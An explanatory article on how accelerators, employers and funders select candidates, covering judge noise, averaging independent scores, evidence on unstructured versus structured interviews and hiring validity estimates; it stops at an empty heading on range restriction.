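# Panel interviews, independent scoring and first impressions in expert selection, from hiring to startup accelerators

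## Validity, noise and why independent scores are averaged

A startup accelerator is a short, fixed-term programme that admits young companies in cohorts and gives them training, and often money in exchange for equity. Suppose one has 12 places and 1,000 applicants. The staff and a few outside investors know the business well, but nobody can tell from a slide deck which of these companies will be worth a great deal in eight years. Accelerators usually read the applications, invite the promising founders in to talk, discuss them as a group and decide. Employers, many research funders and many investment committees choose in much the same way.

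Critics of this procedure would rather have each judge score the candidates alone, with places going to those with the highest average scores. An accelerator can make three separate choices here, though the argument tends to treat them as a single choice between the panel and the scores.

Judges can decide from the written application alone or interview the candidates. An unstructured interview is a conversation with no fixed questions or scoring guide, from which the interviewer forms an overall impression. In a structured interview, interviewers ask every candidate the same job-related questions and score the answers against a guide. An interview is called a panel interview when two or more assessors meet the candidate together.

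In independent scoring, each judge records a score before learning what the others think. The judges can still confer afterwards.

Finally, the organisation has to turn several opinions into one decision. The panel can discuss each candidate until it agrees on a single rating, or the organisation can combine the scores by a fixed rule. Using a fixed rule is called mechanical combination, while combining the scores by judgement is called holistic combination. The simplest rule is the average rule, which selects the candidates with the highest mean scores. Some venture investors prefer a champion rule and back a company whenever one partner is strongly in favour.

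The invented accelerator resembles a real one. Fitzgerald and Ray (2025), in *How do Venture Capitalists (actually) make investment decisions?*, obtained the complete selection records of a programme run by an American venture capital firm, covering ten cohorts between 2017 and 2019, with 9,068 applications and 120 admitted companies. After a junior employee's first screen, everyone at the firm scored the remaining applications alone, using a pitch deck and a long questionnaire, and could not see one another's scores. The firm averaged the scores and invited the top tenth to a 30-minute interview with all available staff. The interviewers discussed each company openly before writing down their own scores, which the firm again averaged. A longer second interview worked the same way, and the firm made offers in order of rank until it had filled its 12 to 16 places.

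This firm met the candidates, discussed them before scoring, and combined the scores by formula. Calling that "a panel decision" or "a scoring decision" would leave out most of the process. The meetings and discussions began at the same stage, so if the scores got better or worse then, either could be the reason.

### Validity, reliability and the missing rejects

The standard measure of a selection method is predictive validity, the correlation between a rating given at selection and a later outcome such as job performance or startup survival. A validity of 0 means the rating has no linear relationship with the outcome, and 1 means it predicts the outcome perfectly. The values found in selection research can look small, but they can make a large difference when there are many applicants per place. If scores and outcomes both followed bell curves, the 12 top-scoring companies out of 1,000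 would on average score about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean. Multiplying that by the validity gives their average outcome, so at a validity of 0.30 they would do about 0.8 standard deviations better than the average applicant. Startup outcomes are much more lopsided than a bell curve, so for accelerators this calculation shows little more than the direction of the effect.

Incremental validity is the accuracy that a source of information adds to what the selector already had. It can be zero even when predictive validity is respectable. For example, an interviewer whose impression mostly echoes the candidate's CV will predict performance about as well as the CV does and add nothing. Fafchamps and Woodruff tested whether judges' scores had incremental validity in *Identifying Gazelles*, a World Bank Group study of a business plan competition. Entrants submitted plans of six to eight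 pages and defended them before three or four judges, and the researchers surveyed them separately. A survey measure of ability correlated strongly with later growth, but the panel's scores still improved the prediction after the researchers took the survey measures into account.

Inter-rater reliability is how closely separate judges' scores of the same candidates agree. A common measure is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between candidates rather than differences between judges or chance. The largest recent dataset, 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian research funders, comes from *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026). The reliability of a single review was between 0.18 and 0.29, depending on the funder. Averaging the three to five reviews that an application typically received raised this to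 between 0.50 and 0.65. The funders would have needed 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a conventional mark for "good" reliability.

High reliability does not guarantee validity. Five judges who all reward a polished slide deck will agree closely, but if polish is unrelated to survival, their scores will not predict which startups survive.

Both measures suffer from range restriction, the distortion that arises when outcomes are available only for the candidates who got in. The accelerator can compare scores with outcomes only for the 12 companies it admitted, not for the 988 it rejected. Those 12 all scored highly, so the small differences between their scores can explain little of the variation in their outcomes. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a true validity of 0.30 across all 1,000 applicants would shrink to about 0.10 among the top 12, and with so few companies,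 chance would hide a correlation that small. A programme that finds its scores barely predicted success within its portfolio has therefore learned very little about whether the scores were any good.

A narrow spread of scores also lowers reliability. At the Foundation Dam, one of the four Norwegian funders, reviewers differed by fewer points than reviewers at the other three, yet reliability was the lowest, at 0.18. Hesselberg and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of scores, which made even small disagreements large relative to the differences between applications.

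### Bias and the three kinds of noise

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, gave the best-known account of why judges disagree in the book *Noise* (2021). They divide error into two parts. Bias is the average error. Noise is unwanted variation in judgements of the same case, between judges or within one judge. Kahneman gave the central equation in an interview with Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*:

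mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose a startup deserves 60 points out of 100 and five judges give it 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90. Their average is 70, so the bias is 10 points and bias squared is 100. The variance of the scores around that average is 200, which is noise squared. The judges' errors are −10, 0, 10, 20 and 30, and the mean of their squares is 300, which equals bias squared plus noise squared.

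If judges' random errors are independent, the mean of five scores has a fifth of the noise variance of one score. In this example, the expected squared error would fall from 300 to 140. The bias would not change, because averaging cannot remove an error that all the judges share. A bias that adds ten points to every company doesn't affect the ranking, but one that favours founders from certain universities does, and adding judges with the same prejudice will not correct it.

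Level noise is the part of noise that comes from differences in judges' average scores. Pattern noise comes from differences in which candidates they favour. Hesselberg and colleagues give the example of one reviewer who is consistently harsher than colleagues on quantitative proposals and another who is harsher on qualitative ones. Occasion noise is variation in one judge's scores caused by passing circumstances, such as fatigue or the order of candidates. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes, 2024) summarises the book as saying that total noise squared equals level noise squared plus pattern noise squared, with occasion noise counted as part of pattern noise.

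Level noise is the easiest kind of noise to deal with when designing a selection process. Suppose one of five judges gives everybody ten points more than her colleagues do. If she scores all 1,000 applicants, every applicant's average rises by two points and the ranking does not change. If she scores only 200 of them, those 200 get a two-point bonus, and some of them will take places from better companies.

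González-Uribe and Reyes (2019), in *Identifying and Boosting “Gazelles”*, measured how much scores depended on the judge at ValleE, an accelerator in Cali, Colombia. After a first filter, 135 applications remained for 50 judges to score. Each application went to three randomly chosen judges, each judge read about eight applications, and the 35 applications with the highest average scores were accepted. Because the judges' sets of applications overlapped, the researchers could use a regression to separate each application's quality, as the judges saw it, from each judge's generosity. On a scale from 0 to 1, with a mean score of 0.7, the most generous judge added 0.26 to an application's score and the strictest subtracted 0.28. Drawing the strictest judge instead of the most generous one would therefore lower an applicant's three-judge average by about 0.18, regardless of the quality of the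 business.

These are the two extremes of 50 estimates, each based on about eight scores, so chance has probably made them somewhat more extreme. But the differences as a whole were far too large to be due to chance. The raw averages correlated at 0.83 with the averages the researchers had corrected for generosity. That is high, but a fair number of places near the cut-off could still go to different candidates after the correction.

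Level noise is not always this large. When Hesselberg and colleagues rescaled the scores to remove each reviewer's leniency or strictness, disagreement fell by only about 1.5%. Almost all of the disagreement in the Norwegian data was therefore about particular applications, which is pattern noise. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein tentatively suggest that pattern noise is usually the larger part. An accelerator where every judge scores every applicant, like the American one, avoids the effects of level noise but still has all of its pattern noise, which averaging can reduce but not remove.

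Some apparent pattern noise reflects knowledge. An engineer who marks down a battery company may have spotted a flaw that the other judges lack the training to see. Reviewers the Norwegian funders had picked for their subject expertise disagreed about 15% more than other reviewers, contrary to what the researchers had predicted. One explanation they suggest is that experts are more aware of points on which informed people legitimately differ. Measuring how much reviewers disagree cannot separate these legitimate differences from idiosyncrasy.

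### Noise audits

An organisation can measure its own noise fairly cheaply with a noise audit. People who do interchangeable work separately judge the same realistic cases and put a number on each. The organisers then measure how much the numbers for each case vary. They do not need to know the right answer, because if judgements of the same case vary, their errors must vary too.

Kahneman first became interested in noise through an audit at an insurance company, where underwriters set premiums for the same cases. Noise was measured by picking two underwriters at random and dividing the difference between their premiums by the average of the two, according to his account, reprinted in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019). The company's executives expected a difference of about 10%. Nesterak reports that it was about 55%. If one underwriter quoted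 $7,250, a typical colleague might quote $12,750 for the same risk. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* reports a figure of 43% for the company's claims adjusters.

An accelerator could run the same kind of noise audit by having all its judges assess the same twenty old applications. This would show how much a decision depends on which judge reads the application, but not whether the judges can identify companies that will succeed. If underwriters all charged half the correct premium, for example, a noise audit would find no disagreement among them.

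### What another judge is worth

To get from noise to accuracy, one needs to know how well the average of several judges predicts the outcome. The psychologist Robin Hogarth worked this out in 1978, and Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, restate his result. Let v be the validity of one judge, r the correlation between any two judges' scores, and k the number of judges. Then

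validity of the mean = v × √( k / (1 + (k − 1)r) )

If the outcome and every judge's scores are scaled to have variance 1, the covariance between the judges' average and the outcome is v, the same as for a typical single judge. But the average varies less than one judge's scores because the judges' individual quirks partly cancel. Its variance is (1 + (k − 1)r)/k, and dividing the covariance by the square root of that variance gives the formula. If r is 1, the judges' scores are identical, so nothing cancels and the average of five judges predicts the outcome no better than one judge does.

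If five judges each have a validity of 0.20 and their scores correlate at 0.30, close to what the Norwegian data suggest for single reviews, their average score has a validity of 0.20 × √(5/2.2), or about 0.30. If talking before scoring raises the correlation between their scores to 0.70 but leaves each judge's own validity at 0.20, the validity of the average falls to 0.20 × √(5/3.8), or about 0.23.

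| Judges | Validity of the mean, r = 0.30 | Validity of the mean, r = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 9 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| No limit | 0.37 | 0.24 |

Two judges who correlate at 0.30 do better than any number who correlate at 0.70. A panel of k judges who correlate at r is as good as k/(1 + (k − 1)r) fully independent judges. For the five judges, that is about 2.3 before talking and 1.3 after. Broomell and Budescu cite an experiment in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast the magazine's advertising pages and correlated at 0.60. By this measure, the thirteen were equivalent to about 1.6 independent forecasters.

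Conversation is only one reason judges' scores correlate. Judges also read the same documents and have similar training. In Broomell and Budescu's model, the strongest influence is how far the pieces of evidence point the same way. Little of the agreement in the worked example has to do with the outcome. If two judges with a validity of 0.20 shared only their grasp of which companies will succeed, their scores would correlate at 0.04, the square of 0.20. The rest of the 0.30 correlation is agreement about things that do not predict success.

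Discussion therefore helps only if it makes the individual judges better. In the example, v must rise from 0.20 to about 0.26 just to bring the panel back to 0.30. Judges can reach that level simply by each moving halfway towards the group's average after the discussion. The correlation between judges then rises to about 0.70, and each judge's validity rises to about 0.26 because each has taken in some of the others' information, but the average of the five scores stays exactly the same, so the panel's validity does not change. Discussion does better if somebody brings up a fact the others had missed or corrects a misreading. It does worse if the group moves towards whoever spoke first or sounded most certain, since that person's errors then enter everybody's score and no longer cancel.

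Agreement after a meeting does not show which of these cases occurred. Hesselberg and colleagues point out that agreement on grant panels can rise without any gain in information, because members defer to authority or are swayed by an early number, and that a single agreed rating hides how far apart they were. Discussion does not always bring judges closer together, either. *Improving the use of expert opinion in disease risk analysis for conservation translocations* (2026) reports a noise audit of seven experts who estimated disease risks for the release of the sihek, a kingfisher. Between two rounds of a procedure that includes discussion, noise rose for nine of 20 estimates, fell for seven and did not change for four.

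We have to look to the experiments with interviewers, grant reviewers and investors to see whether real discussions raise v far enough. The same arithmetic applies to meeting the candidate. If all the judges interview the same charming founder on the same afternoon, each may learn something, but they also come away with a shared impression that averaging cannot cancel.

The formula uses a single v, so it assumes that all judges are equally skilled. Hogarth's version uses the average validity and the average correlation, so it also works for judges of differing skill, provided their scores are equally spread out. But a plain average may be the wrong rule for such a panel. If one judge has a validity of 0.40 and the other four have 0.15, the average validity is still 0.20 and the panel still reaches about 0.30, so the best judge would do better alone. To use this, an accelerator would have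 to identify its best judge from only a dozen outcomes per cohort, most of which take years to arrive.

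## Experiments that compare an unstructured interview with no interview

Reviews of hiring research have long found that unstructured interviews predict job performance poorly, but a poor predictor can still be useful if it adds information to the file. Testing this requires the same judges to make predictions with and without an interview. Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013), in *Belief in the unstructured interview*, had judges predict students' grades both ways, and knew of little earlier evidence of this kind.

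### Predicting another student's grades

Dana and colleagues recruited 76 undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University as interviewers and employed five other students as interviewees. Each interviewer talked to one interviewee for 20 minutes and then predicted that student's grade point average (GPA) for a particular semester, on a scale that runs up to 4.0. Two interviewees took part in two different semesters, so there were seven GPAs to predict.

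Before the interview, the interviewers knew the student's age, major, year and course schedule. Afterward, the researchers told them the student's GPA from all earlier semesters and said that this figure alone was the best statistical predictor of grades at the university. Later, 68 of the interviewers used the same kinds of background information to predict the GPA of a second student, without meeting that student.

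There were three kinds of interview. In the natural version, 25 interviewers could ask whatever they liked. Another 25 could ask only questions with two possible answers, such as yes or no, and the interviewee answered truthfully. The remaining 26 had the same restriction, but after a break halfway through, the interviewee secretly began to answer at random. The interviewee looked at the first letters of the last two words of each question, and said yes if both letters came from the same half of the alphabet and no otherwise. For example, "Do you finish your homework early?" gets a yes and "Do you finish your work early?" gets a no. Some interviewees worried that the interviewers would discover the trick, but the random interviews went much like the others.

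| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with actual GPA |
|---|---|
| Past GPA alone | 0.65 |
| Judges with the file and no interview | 0.61 |
| Judges with the file and an interview (all three kinds) | 0.31 |
| – natural interview | 0.29 |
| – two-answer interview, truthful | 0.20 |
| – two-answer interview, random after the break | 0.42 |

The three kinds of interview did not differ reliably from one another, so the 0.42 is not evidence that nonsense answers lead to better predictions than truthful ones. The drop from 0.61 to 0.31 was statistically significant. Interviewers could have reached 0.65 by using the past GPA the researchers had given them as their prediction.

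The interviewers' predictions correlated with past GPA at about 0.58 on average. If everything else in the predictions had been noise, they would have correlated with actual GPA at roughly 0.38, which is 0.58 times the 0.65 correlation between past and actual GPA. The real figure was slightly lower, so there is no sign that the interviewers learned anything from the conversation that helped them predict grades.

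The size of the harm depends on a correlation of 0.65 across only seven GPAs. With a different seven, it could easily have been 0.3 or 0.9. The interviewers also always predicted the interviewed student's GPA first, so practice could explain some of the improvement on the second student, although nobody told them how accurate that prediction was.

In a second experiment, Dana and colleagues recorded eight new interviewees twice each, once answering truthfully and once answering at random throughout. 64 students each watched one recording before predicting GPAs. Their predictions correlated with actual GPA at 0.28 after watching an interview and at 0.26 without one. Past GPA alone correlated at only 0.37 for these eight interviewees. When the researchers pooled the two experiments, the interview still made predictions significantly worse, but nearly all of the harm came from the first experiment,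 where past grades predicted GPA much better than in the second. The interview did not make predictions significantly better in either experiment.

### Sensemaking and dilution

Dana and colleagues explain the results partly by "sensemaking", interviewers' ability to build a coherent impression out of almost anything the interviewee says. If an answer doesn't fit, the interviewer can revise the impression or ask follow-up questions until the answers fit.

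In one example, a woman arrived for a panel interview thinking she was five minutes early, but the panel had expected her 25 minutes earlier. She was relaxed, the interview went well and the panel offered her the job on the spot. One interviewer later praised how composed she had been after turning up so late. Nobody on the panel had asked her about the time, and they could have interpreted the same calm as arrogance.

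In the first experiment, interviewers who got random answers were as satisfied as the rest. On a scale from 1 to 4, their agreement that they could infer a lot about the person was 2.85, compared with 2.80 after natural interviews and 2.72 after truthful two-answer interviews. They also agreed most strongly, at 3.31, that the interview had provided valuable information for the prediction. These differences are small enough to be chance, and half of each random interview was truthful. But in the second experiment, students who watched interviews that were random from start to finish were just as satisfied. The researchers then told them that half of the recordings were random and asked which kind they had seen, and 19 of the 32 thought theirs was genuine.

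"Dilution" is the tendency to give good information less weight when irrelevant information comes with it. An interviewer learns about a student's hobbies, accent and opinion of the cafeteria. The interviewer would predict best by ignoring nearly all of this and staying close to past GPA, but people find that hard, and each irrelevant detail moves their prediction a little away from the best evidence. Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley used snippets from interviews when they first studied the effect in 1981.

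Most people do not expect dilution. Dana and colleagues described the first experiment to 169 other students, including that judges would see past GPA. They asked the students to rank the kinds of interview, along with no interview, by how much they would want each for making accurate predictions. The students knew that the answers in a random interview would be random, but 96 of them (57%) still preferred one to no interview, and 56% ranked no interview last. This preference is not unreasonable on its face, because a random interview still shows how a student dresses and speaks. Extra information cannot hurt someone who can disregard it, and the students apparently believed they could.

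### How a weak signal does harm

A selector can lose accuracy by adding an interview even if the interview contains some real information. Suppose the file correlates with the outcome at 0.60, the interview correlates with it at 0.20, and the file and the interview correlate with each other at 0.20. Put both scores on the same scale, with a variance of 1, and give the interview w times the weight of the file. The validity of the combined score is then

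validity = (0.60 + 0.20w) / √(1 + w² + 0.40w)

The numerator is the covariance between the combined score and the outcome, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the combined score. Giving the interview more weight raises the numerator slightly, but it also adds variation unrelated to the outcome.

| Interview's share of the total weight | Validity of the combined score |
|---|---|
| 0% (file only) | 0.60 |
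| 12.5% (the best possible) | 0.61 |
| 23% | 0.60 |
| 33% | 0.58 |
| 50% | 0.52 |
| 67% | 0.42 |
| 100% (interview only) | 0.20 |

Even the best weights, seven to one in favour of the file, raise validity by less than 0.01 over the file alone, because much of what the interview gets right is already in the file. An interview that added no new information would still correlate with the outcome at 0.12, which is its correlation with the file (0.20) times the file's validity (0.60). Only the remaining 0.08 of the interview's 0.20 validity reflects new information. With equal weights, validity falls from 0.60 to 0.52, so the selector would have done better to skip the interview.

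Selectors give interviews a lot of weight. *Validity of Interviews for Admissions Evaluation* (Kelman and Canger, 1994) reports that American veterinary schools that interviewed applicants gave the interview between 10% and 55% of the total, most often 25%. In the example, giving the interview 25% would do very slightly worse than having no interview. The real weight also depends on how spread out the scores are, so an interview in which nearly everybody gets 16 out of 22 counts for less than its official share. *Assessing Personal Qualities in Medical School Admissions* (Albanese, Snow and colleagues, 2003) cites a survey in which 61% of 107 medical schools called interview data the most important variable in their selection. People who combine the evidence in their heads have no official weights and cannot easily tell how much an interview has influenced them.

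The harm depends on the file being a strong predictor. If the file's validity were also 0.20, with everything else unchanged, weighting the file and the interview equally would raise validity from 0.20 to 0.26. This is the best objection to generalizing from the grades experiment, in which the file contained an earlier measurement of what the judges had to predict.

### Hiring managers and interview scores

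Dana (2017) later described the work in a *New York Times* article headlined "The Utter Uselessness of Job Interviews". Marginal Revolution's *Do interviews matter?* (2022), which defends interviewing, objects to that title and points out that the article refers mainly to one study. The interviewers in that study were undergraduates with no training and no stake in the result, and people who hire for a living might do better.

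*Overconfidence in personnel selection* (Kausel, Culbertson and Madrid, 2016) reports two experiments with people responsible for hiring decisions. According to Scientific American's *Interviews May Lead Us Astray When Hiring Someone*, the managers saw pairs of profiles based on real airline employees and picked the one they thought was the better performer. All of them saw scores from tests of intelligence and conscientiousness, and some also saw scores from an unstructured interview. The managers who saw the interview scores were less likely to pick the employee who had actually performed better on the job.

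These managers never met the candidates and saw the interview only as one more number, so they could not be charmed by a candidate or build a story from a conversation. The result therefore resembles the weighting example, in which a selector loses accuracy by giving a weak predictor too much weight. It is less informative about how much an experienced interviewer learns from meeting a candidate.

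The managers who saw interview scores were also more overconfident. Overconfidence here is the gap between confidence and accuracy, so someone who is 80% sure of each choice and right 60% of the time is overconfident by 20 points. In a third experiment, undergraduates did a similar task and could bet points on their forecasts. Those who saw interview scores were more overconfident and lost more of their bets. Investors decide how much to put into each company as well as which companies to back, so overconfidence could cost them money even when it doesn't change which companies they choose.

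### Schools that took students without relying on the interview

In the experiments, people made predictions about somebody else's students or employees. In a few cases, schools changed how they used interviews in their own admissions, and researchers could follow the students for years.

The best-known case began in 1979, when the Texas legislature required the University of Texas Medical School at Houston to admit 50 more students late in the admissions season. The school filled the places with applicants it had already rejected largely because of their unstructured interviews with faculty. DeVaul and colleagues (1987) compared these students with those the school had initially accepted. According to Dana and colleagues' summary of the findings, the two groups did not differ meaningfully in dropout, academic performance, clinical performance or honours, either at the end of medical school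 or after a further year of training.

Houston gave 50 rejected candidates the same education as its other students, so researchers could see how rejected candidates performed, which they usually can't. The interviewers were faculty choosing their own future students, so amateur interviewers with nothing at stake can't explain the result.

The result shows that the school lost little, if anything, by taking these 50 people, but the interviews may still have contained some information. In a group of 50, the difference between a 5% and a 10% dropout rate is two or three people, which could easily be luck. A medical school also tries to bring every student up to a standard, and four years of the same teaching may have closed a gap that existed at the start. If the rejected students had equally good files and worse interviews, the equal outcomes count directly against the interview. But applicants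 with poor interviews may have stayed in contention because their files were better than average, and those strengths could have made up for real weaknesses the interviewers had noticed.

Cornell's veterinary college provided a second case when it stopped interviewing applicants. Kelman and Canger studied the class of 1992, the last that the college had interviewed. They asked the clinicians who supervised those students in their final year to fill in the same form that the interviewers had used four years earlier, which covered communication, problem-solving and social responsibility and had a maximum score of 22. Across 78 students, the correlation between the interviewers' and the clinicians' scores was −0.07. Range restriction will have lowered this figure, since applicants with poor interviews mostly didn't get in, but one would still have hoped for a positive correlation.

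The clinicians then rated the class of 1993, which the college had admitted without interviews. The interviewed class averaged 15.09 points and the other class 14.62, a difference that was not statistically significant. Kelman and Canger conclude that either the interview made no difference or training had erased it. Because the classes were so small, the results are consistent with the interviewed class being anywhere from slightly worse to almost half a standard deviation better. Many schools would pay for an improvement of that size.

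How well interviews predict also depends on the outcome being measured. Defenders of interviews can fairly say that interviewers want to know how someone will treat patients or colleagues, not what grades they will get, and some of the medical evidence supports them. Albanese and colleagues describe a study in which admission interviews had no significant correlation with a national medical exam but accounted for 10.4% of the variation in supervisors' ratings of third-year students on the wards (a correlation of about 0.32). The most predictive admissions test score accounted for 5.0%. Several studies in other health professions found the same pattern. Many of the interviews had rating scales and some fixed questions, so these studies are not a clean test of unstructured interviews.

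Other positive results look less solid. Albanese and colleagues most emphasize a comparison of 56 students who left medical school early with matched students who finished. The leavers' interview ratings were reportedly 3.1 standard deviations lower overall. With a gap that large, the two groups would hardly overlap, which is hard to believe of any interview. *The roles of personal interview and cognitive abilities at admission* reports that medical students with higher interview grades were much more likely to be among the top-rated in internal medicine six years later, with an odds ratio of 9.4 that was barely significant (p = 0.049). Among students rated by at least three evaluators, the odds ratio was 2.1 and far from significant. The smaller sample could explain some of the difference, but ratings from several evaluators should be more reliable, so a real relationship should have held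 up better.

Supervisors' ratings may also make the interview look more accurate than it is. If a warm manner impresses both interviewers and, later, supervisors, the two sets of scores will correlate whether or not warm students make better doctors.

### Founders with little track record

First-time founders have no equivalent of a past GPA. An application might contain a slide deck, some early sales and two CVs, none of which measures what the accelerator wants to predict. The objection that the interview was tested against a strong file therefore applies well to first-time founders, but less well to a founder who has already built and sold a company.

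A file that predicts poorly leaves more room for an interview to improve the prediction, but it doesn't make the interview informative. If the file has a validity of 0.20 and the interview only 0.05, with a correlation of 0.20 between them, weighting them equally lowers the combined validity to 0.16. Dana and colleagues' second experiment comes closest to direct evidence. Past grades were a much weaker predictor there, and the interview still added almost nothing.

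Accelerators also tend to interview only the applicants with the best files, which reduces the harm from overweighting the interview even when the file is a strong predictor. In the first weighting example, if only the top tenth by file score are interviewed and all the scores follow bell curves, range restriction cuts the file's validity within this shortlist from 0.60 to about 0.29, and the interview's from 0.20 to about 0.12. Rescaling both scores within the shortlist and weighting them equally gives a validity of 0.28, almost the same as using the file alone. Even the best weights give only about 0.31, a small improvement for a day of everybody's time.

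The objection about outcomes is plausible for startups, but none of these studies tests it. Founders have to persuade customers, employees and later investors, and a conversation lets the judges see some of how they do it. But the clinical evidence comes from supervisors' opinions, whereas a company can run out of money even if people like its founder.

Experience is a weaker defence, because a partner who has met a thousand founders has practised interviewing a lot but has learned how only a few of them turned out, usually years later. The faculty in Houston and at Cornell also had experience.

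Interviews also serve purposes other than prediction. Albanese and colleagues include verification and recruitment among these, and Marginal Revolution argues that an interview spreads a good impression of the organisation even among people it doesn't hire. This applies equally to accelerators, since the most promising founders can choose between programmes and will want to know whom they would be working with. But an accelerator can recruit founders without scoring them, by holding the meeting after it has decided or by sending somebody who has no vote. It can check facts, such as whether both founders work full time, by asking about them and recording the answers. Fit, which none of these experiments measured, is harder to separate from the decision, because the staff will spend months advising the founders and one who can't take advice may waste everyone's time.

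For venture investing, the most important possible benefit of an interview is that the interviewer might spot a rare, decisive fact. The psychologist Paul Meehl called such facts "broken legs", because a formula may correctly predict that a man goes to the cinema every week, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should overrule it. Dana and colleagues accept that interviews could in theory be very valuable to someone who cares mainly about avoiding a few serious mistakes, even if they made ordinary predictions slightly worse. Missing one enormous company can cost an investor more than backing ten failures. But Dana and colleagues argue that people who can make sense of random answers will also see broken legs that aren't there. Their experiment covered only seven ordinary GPAs, so it doesn't show how often interviewers are right about extraordinary people. An accelerator could start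 to find out by having interviewers write down any fact they think should overturn a company's written score, admitting some of the companies they would accept and some they would reject because of those facts, and checking years later which judgments were right.

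## Structured interviews and scoring formulas in hiring

An organisation that distrusts unstructured interviews can still meet candidates but change what interviewers ask and how they turn the answers into a score. Kahneman tried this in the Israeli army in the 1950s.

### The Israeli army interview

In 1955 the army asked Kahneman, a young lieutenant with a first degree in psychology and mathematics, to design a better interview for combat soldiers. Its interviewers had been talking to each recruit, forming an impression of how good a soldier he would be and giving him a single score, which predicted very little. Kahneman told Duke in *Deciding, Fast and Slow with Daniel Kahneman* that he had just read Meehl's 1954 book, which compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas, and that it had taught him not to trust intuition too much.

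He chose six traits: sense of duty, sociability, energy, punctuality, capacity for independent thought and what people then called "masculine pride". Each trait had its own set of factual questions. The interviewer asked about one trait and scored it before going on to the next. The interview was still a conversation, and interviewers did not have to read the questions word for word.

The interviewers, whom the army had picked for their intelligence and trained to use their intuition, were close to rebelling. One of them told Kahneman that he was turning them into robots. Kahneman offered a compromise in which they would do the interview his way and complete all six ratings, and then could close their eyes and judge how good a soldier the recruit would be.

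When the performance data came in some months later, the average of the six trait scores predicted overall performance better than the old impressions had. Kahneman was surprised that the closing judgment was just as valid as that average. It also captured something the six scores had missed. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, combining the two gave the best prediction.

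Hogarth's formula for the value of another judge shows why both scores were worth having. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the trait average and the closing judgment each had a validity of 0.30 and correlated with each other at 0.60. Their mean would then have a validity of 0.30 × √(2/1.6), or about 0.34. There would be no gain if the closing judgment simply repeated the trait average.

Kahneman thinks it matters that the overall rating comes last. In an unstructured interview, he told Duke, interviewers form an impression quickly and spend the rest of the time justifying it, so most of the conversation adds little. Interviewers who have to wait collect six separate sets of facts before forming an overall view. The army's results fit this explanation, but they don't isolate the effect of the order. The new interview also changed the questions and made interviewers write down separate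 scores, and no group used the new questions but gave the overall rating first.

### The mediating assessments protocol

Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Sibony later adapted the interview for company decisions such as acquisitions and venture investments. They published the result in MIT Sloan Management Review in 2019 as the "mediating assessments protocol". A mediating assessment is a rating of one attribute, made on the way to the final decision. An investment committee would use the protocol like this:

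1. Before considering a particular company, the committee lists a handful of attributes that matter for the decision, such as the quality of the founding team or how well the company could defend itself against competitors.
2. The people who research the company rate it on each attribute, using only the evidence about that attribute. They ignore how important the attribute is and how well the company did on the others.
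3. The committee meets and takes the attributes one at a time. Members first consider the proposed rating individually, and then the group decides whether to accept or change it. Nobody comments on the company as a whole, unless someone has found a deal-breaker such as accounting fraud.
4. The committee looks at all the ratings side by side. Only now do the members discuss whether to invest, and then they vote.

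The article describes a venture capital firm, "VC Co.", that adopted the protocol. The firm rated founders separately on problem-solving, technical expertise, resilience and open-mindedness. Each rating was a percentile, set using a list of dozens of founders the partners had already met. For technical skills, the partners asked whether a founder belonged with the five or six best people on the list or with the second quartile, rather than whether her skills were "strong". This reduces the level noise in the ratings, because two partners may mean different things by "strong" but can compare a founder with the same named people.

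Members of the firm said that the new meetings saved time, and cited several investments where they believed the protocol had led to a better decision. This is weak evidence because people tend to like a procedure they have chosen, and according to the article, any effect on returns will take years to measure. The case for the protocol rests mostly on the analogy with hiring.

The protocol differs from the army's method at the last step. The army interviewer's intuition was a number with a fixed weight in the final score, whereas the protocol's committee makes the final decision by intuition. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony advise against giving the attributes explicit weights, because executives reject a procedure that seems mechanical and leaves no room for judgment. Their advice may help persuade executives to adopt the protocol, but most of the hiring evidence favours the formula.

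### Eighty-five years of hiring studies

Psychologists have correlated interview scores with later job performance, usually as rated by a supervisor, since the early twentieth century. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter summarised 85 years of research on interviews, tests and other selection methods in an article that became the field's standard reference. They put this correlation, called validity, at 0.51 for structured interviews and 0.38 for unstructured ones. Paul Sackett, Charlene Zhang, Christopher Berry and Filip Lievens revised the estimates in 2022. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists the old and new figures side by side.

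| Selection method | Validity, 1998 estimate | Validity, 2022 estimate | Range covering the middle 80% of settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 to 0.66 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 to 0.57 |
| Scored questionnaire about the applicant's background | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.26 to 0.50 |
| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 to 0.45 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 to 0.49 |
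| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 to 0.39 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 to 0.21 |

Structured interviews moved to the top of the list even though their estimate fell, because the estimates for work samples and cognitive tests fell further. The estimate for unstructured interviews halved.

The last column matters as much as the averages. Sackett and colleagues suggest reading the validity of structured interviews as "0.42, plus or minus 0.24". If the validities follow bell curves, a random structured interview would predict better than a random unstructured one about 82% of the time. An employer who introduces a structured interview will probably gain, but one in ten structured interviews has a validity below 0.18, slightly worse than the average unstructured one. A cautious employer might prefer the background questionnaire, because its validity is only a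 little lower on average and is higher at the low end.

All these figures are corrected correlations, which are higher than those an employer would see in its own data. One correction allows for noise in the supervisors' ratings. If the reliability of the ratings is 0.60, the value Sackett and colleagues mostly used, dividing by the square root of 0.60 raises an observed correlation from 0.30 to 0.39. The two sides largely agree on this correction but disagree on the one for range restriction.

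### The dispute over range restriction

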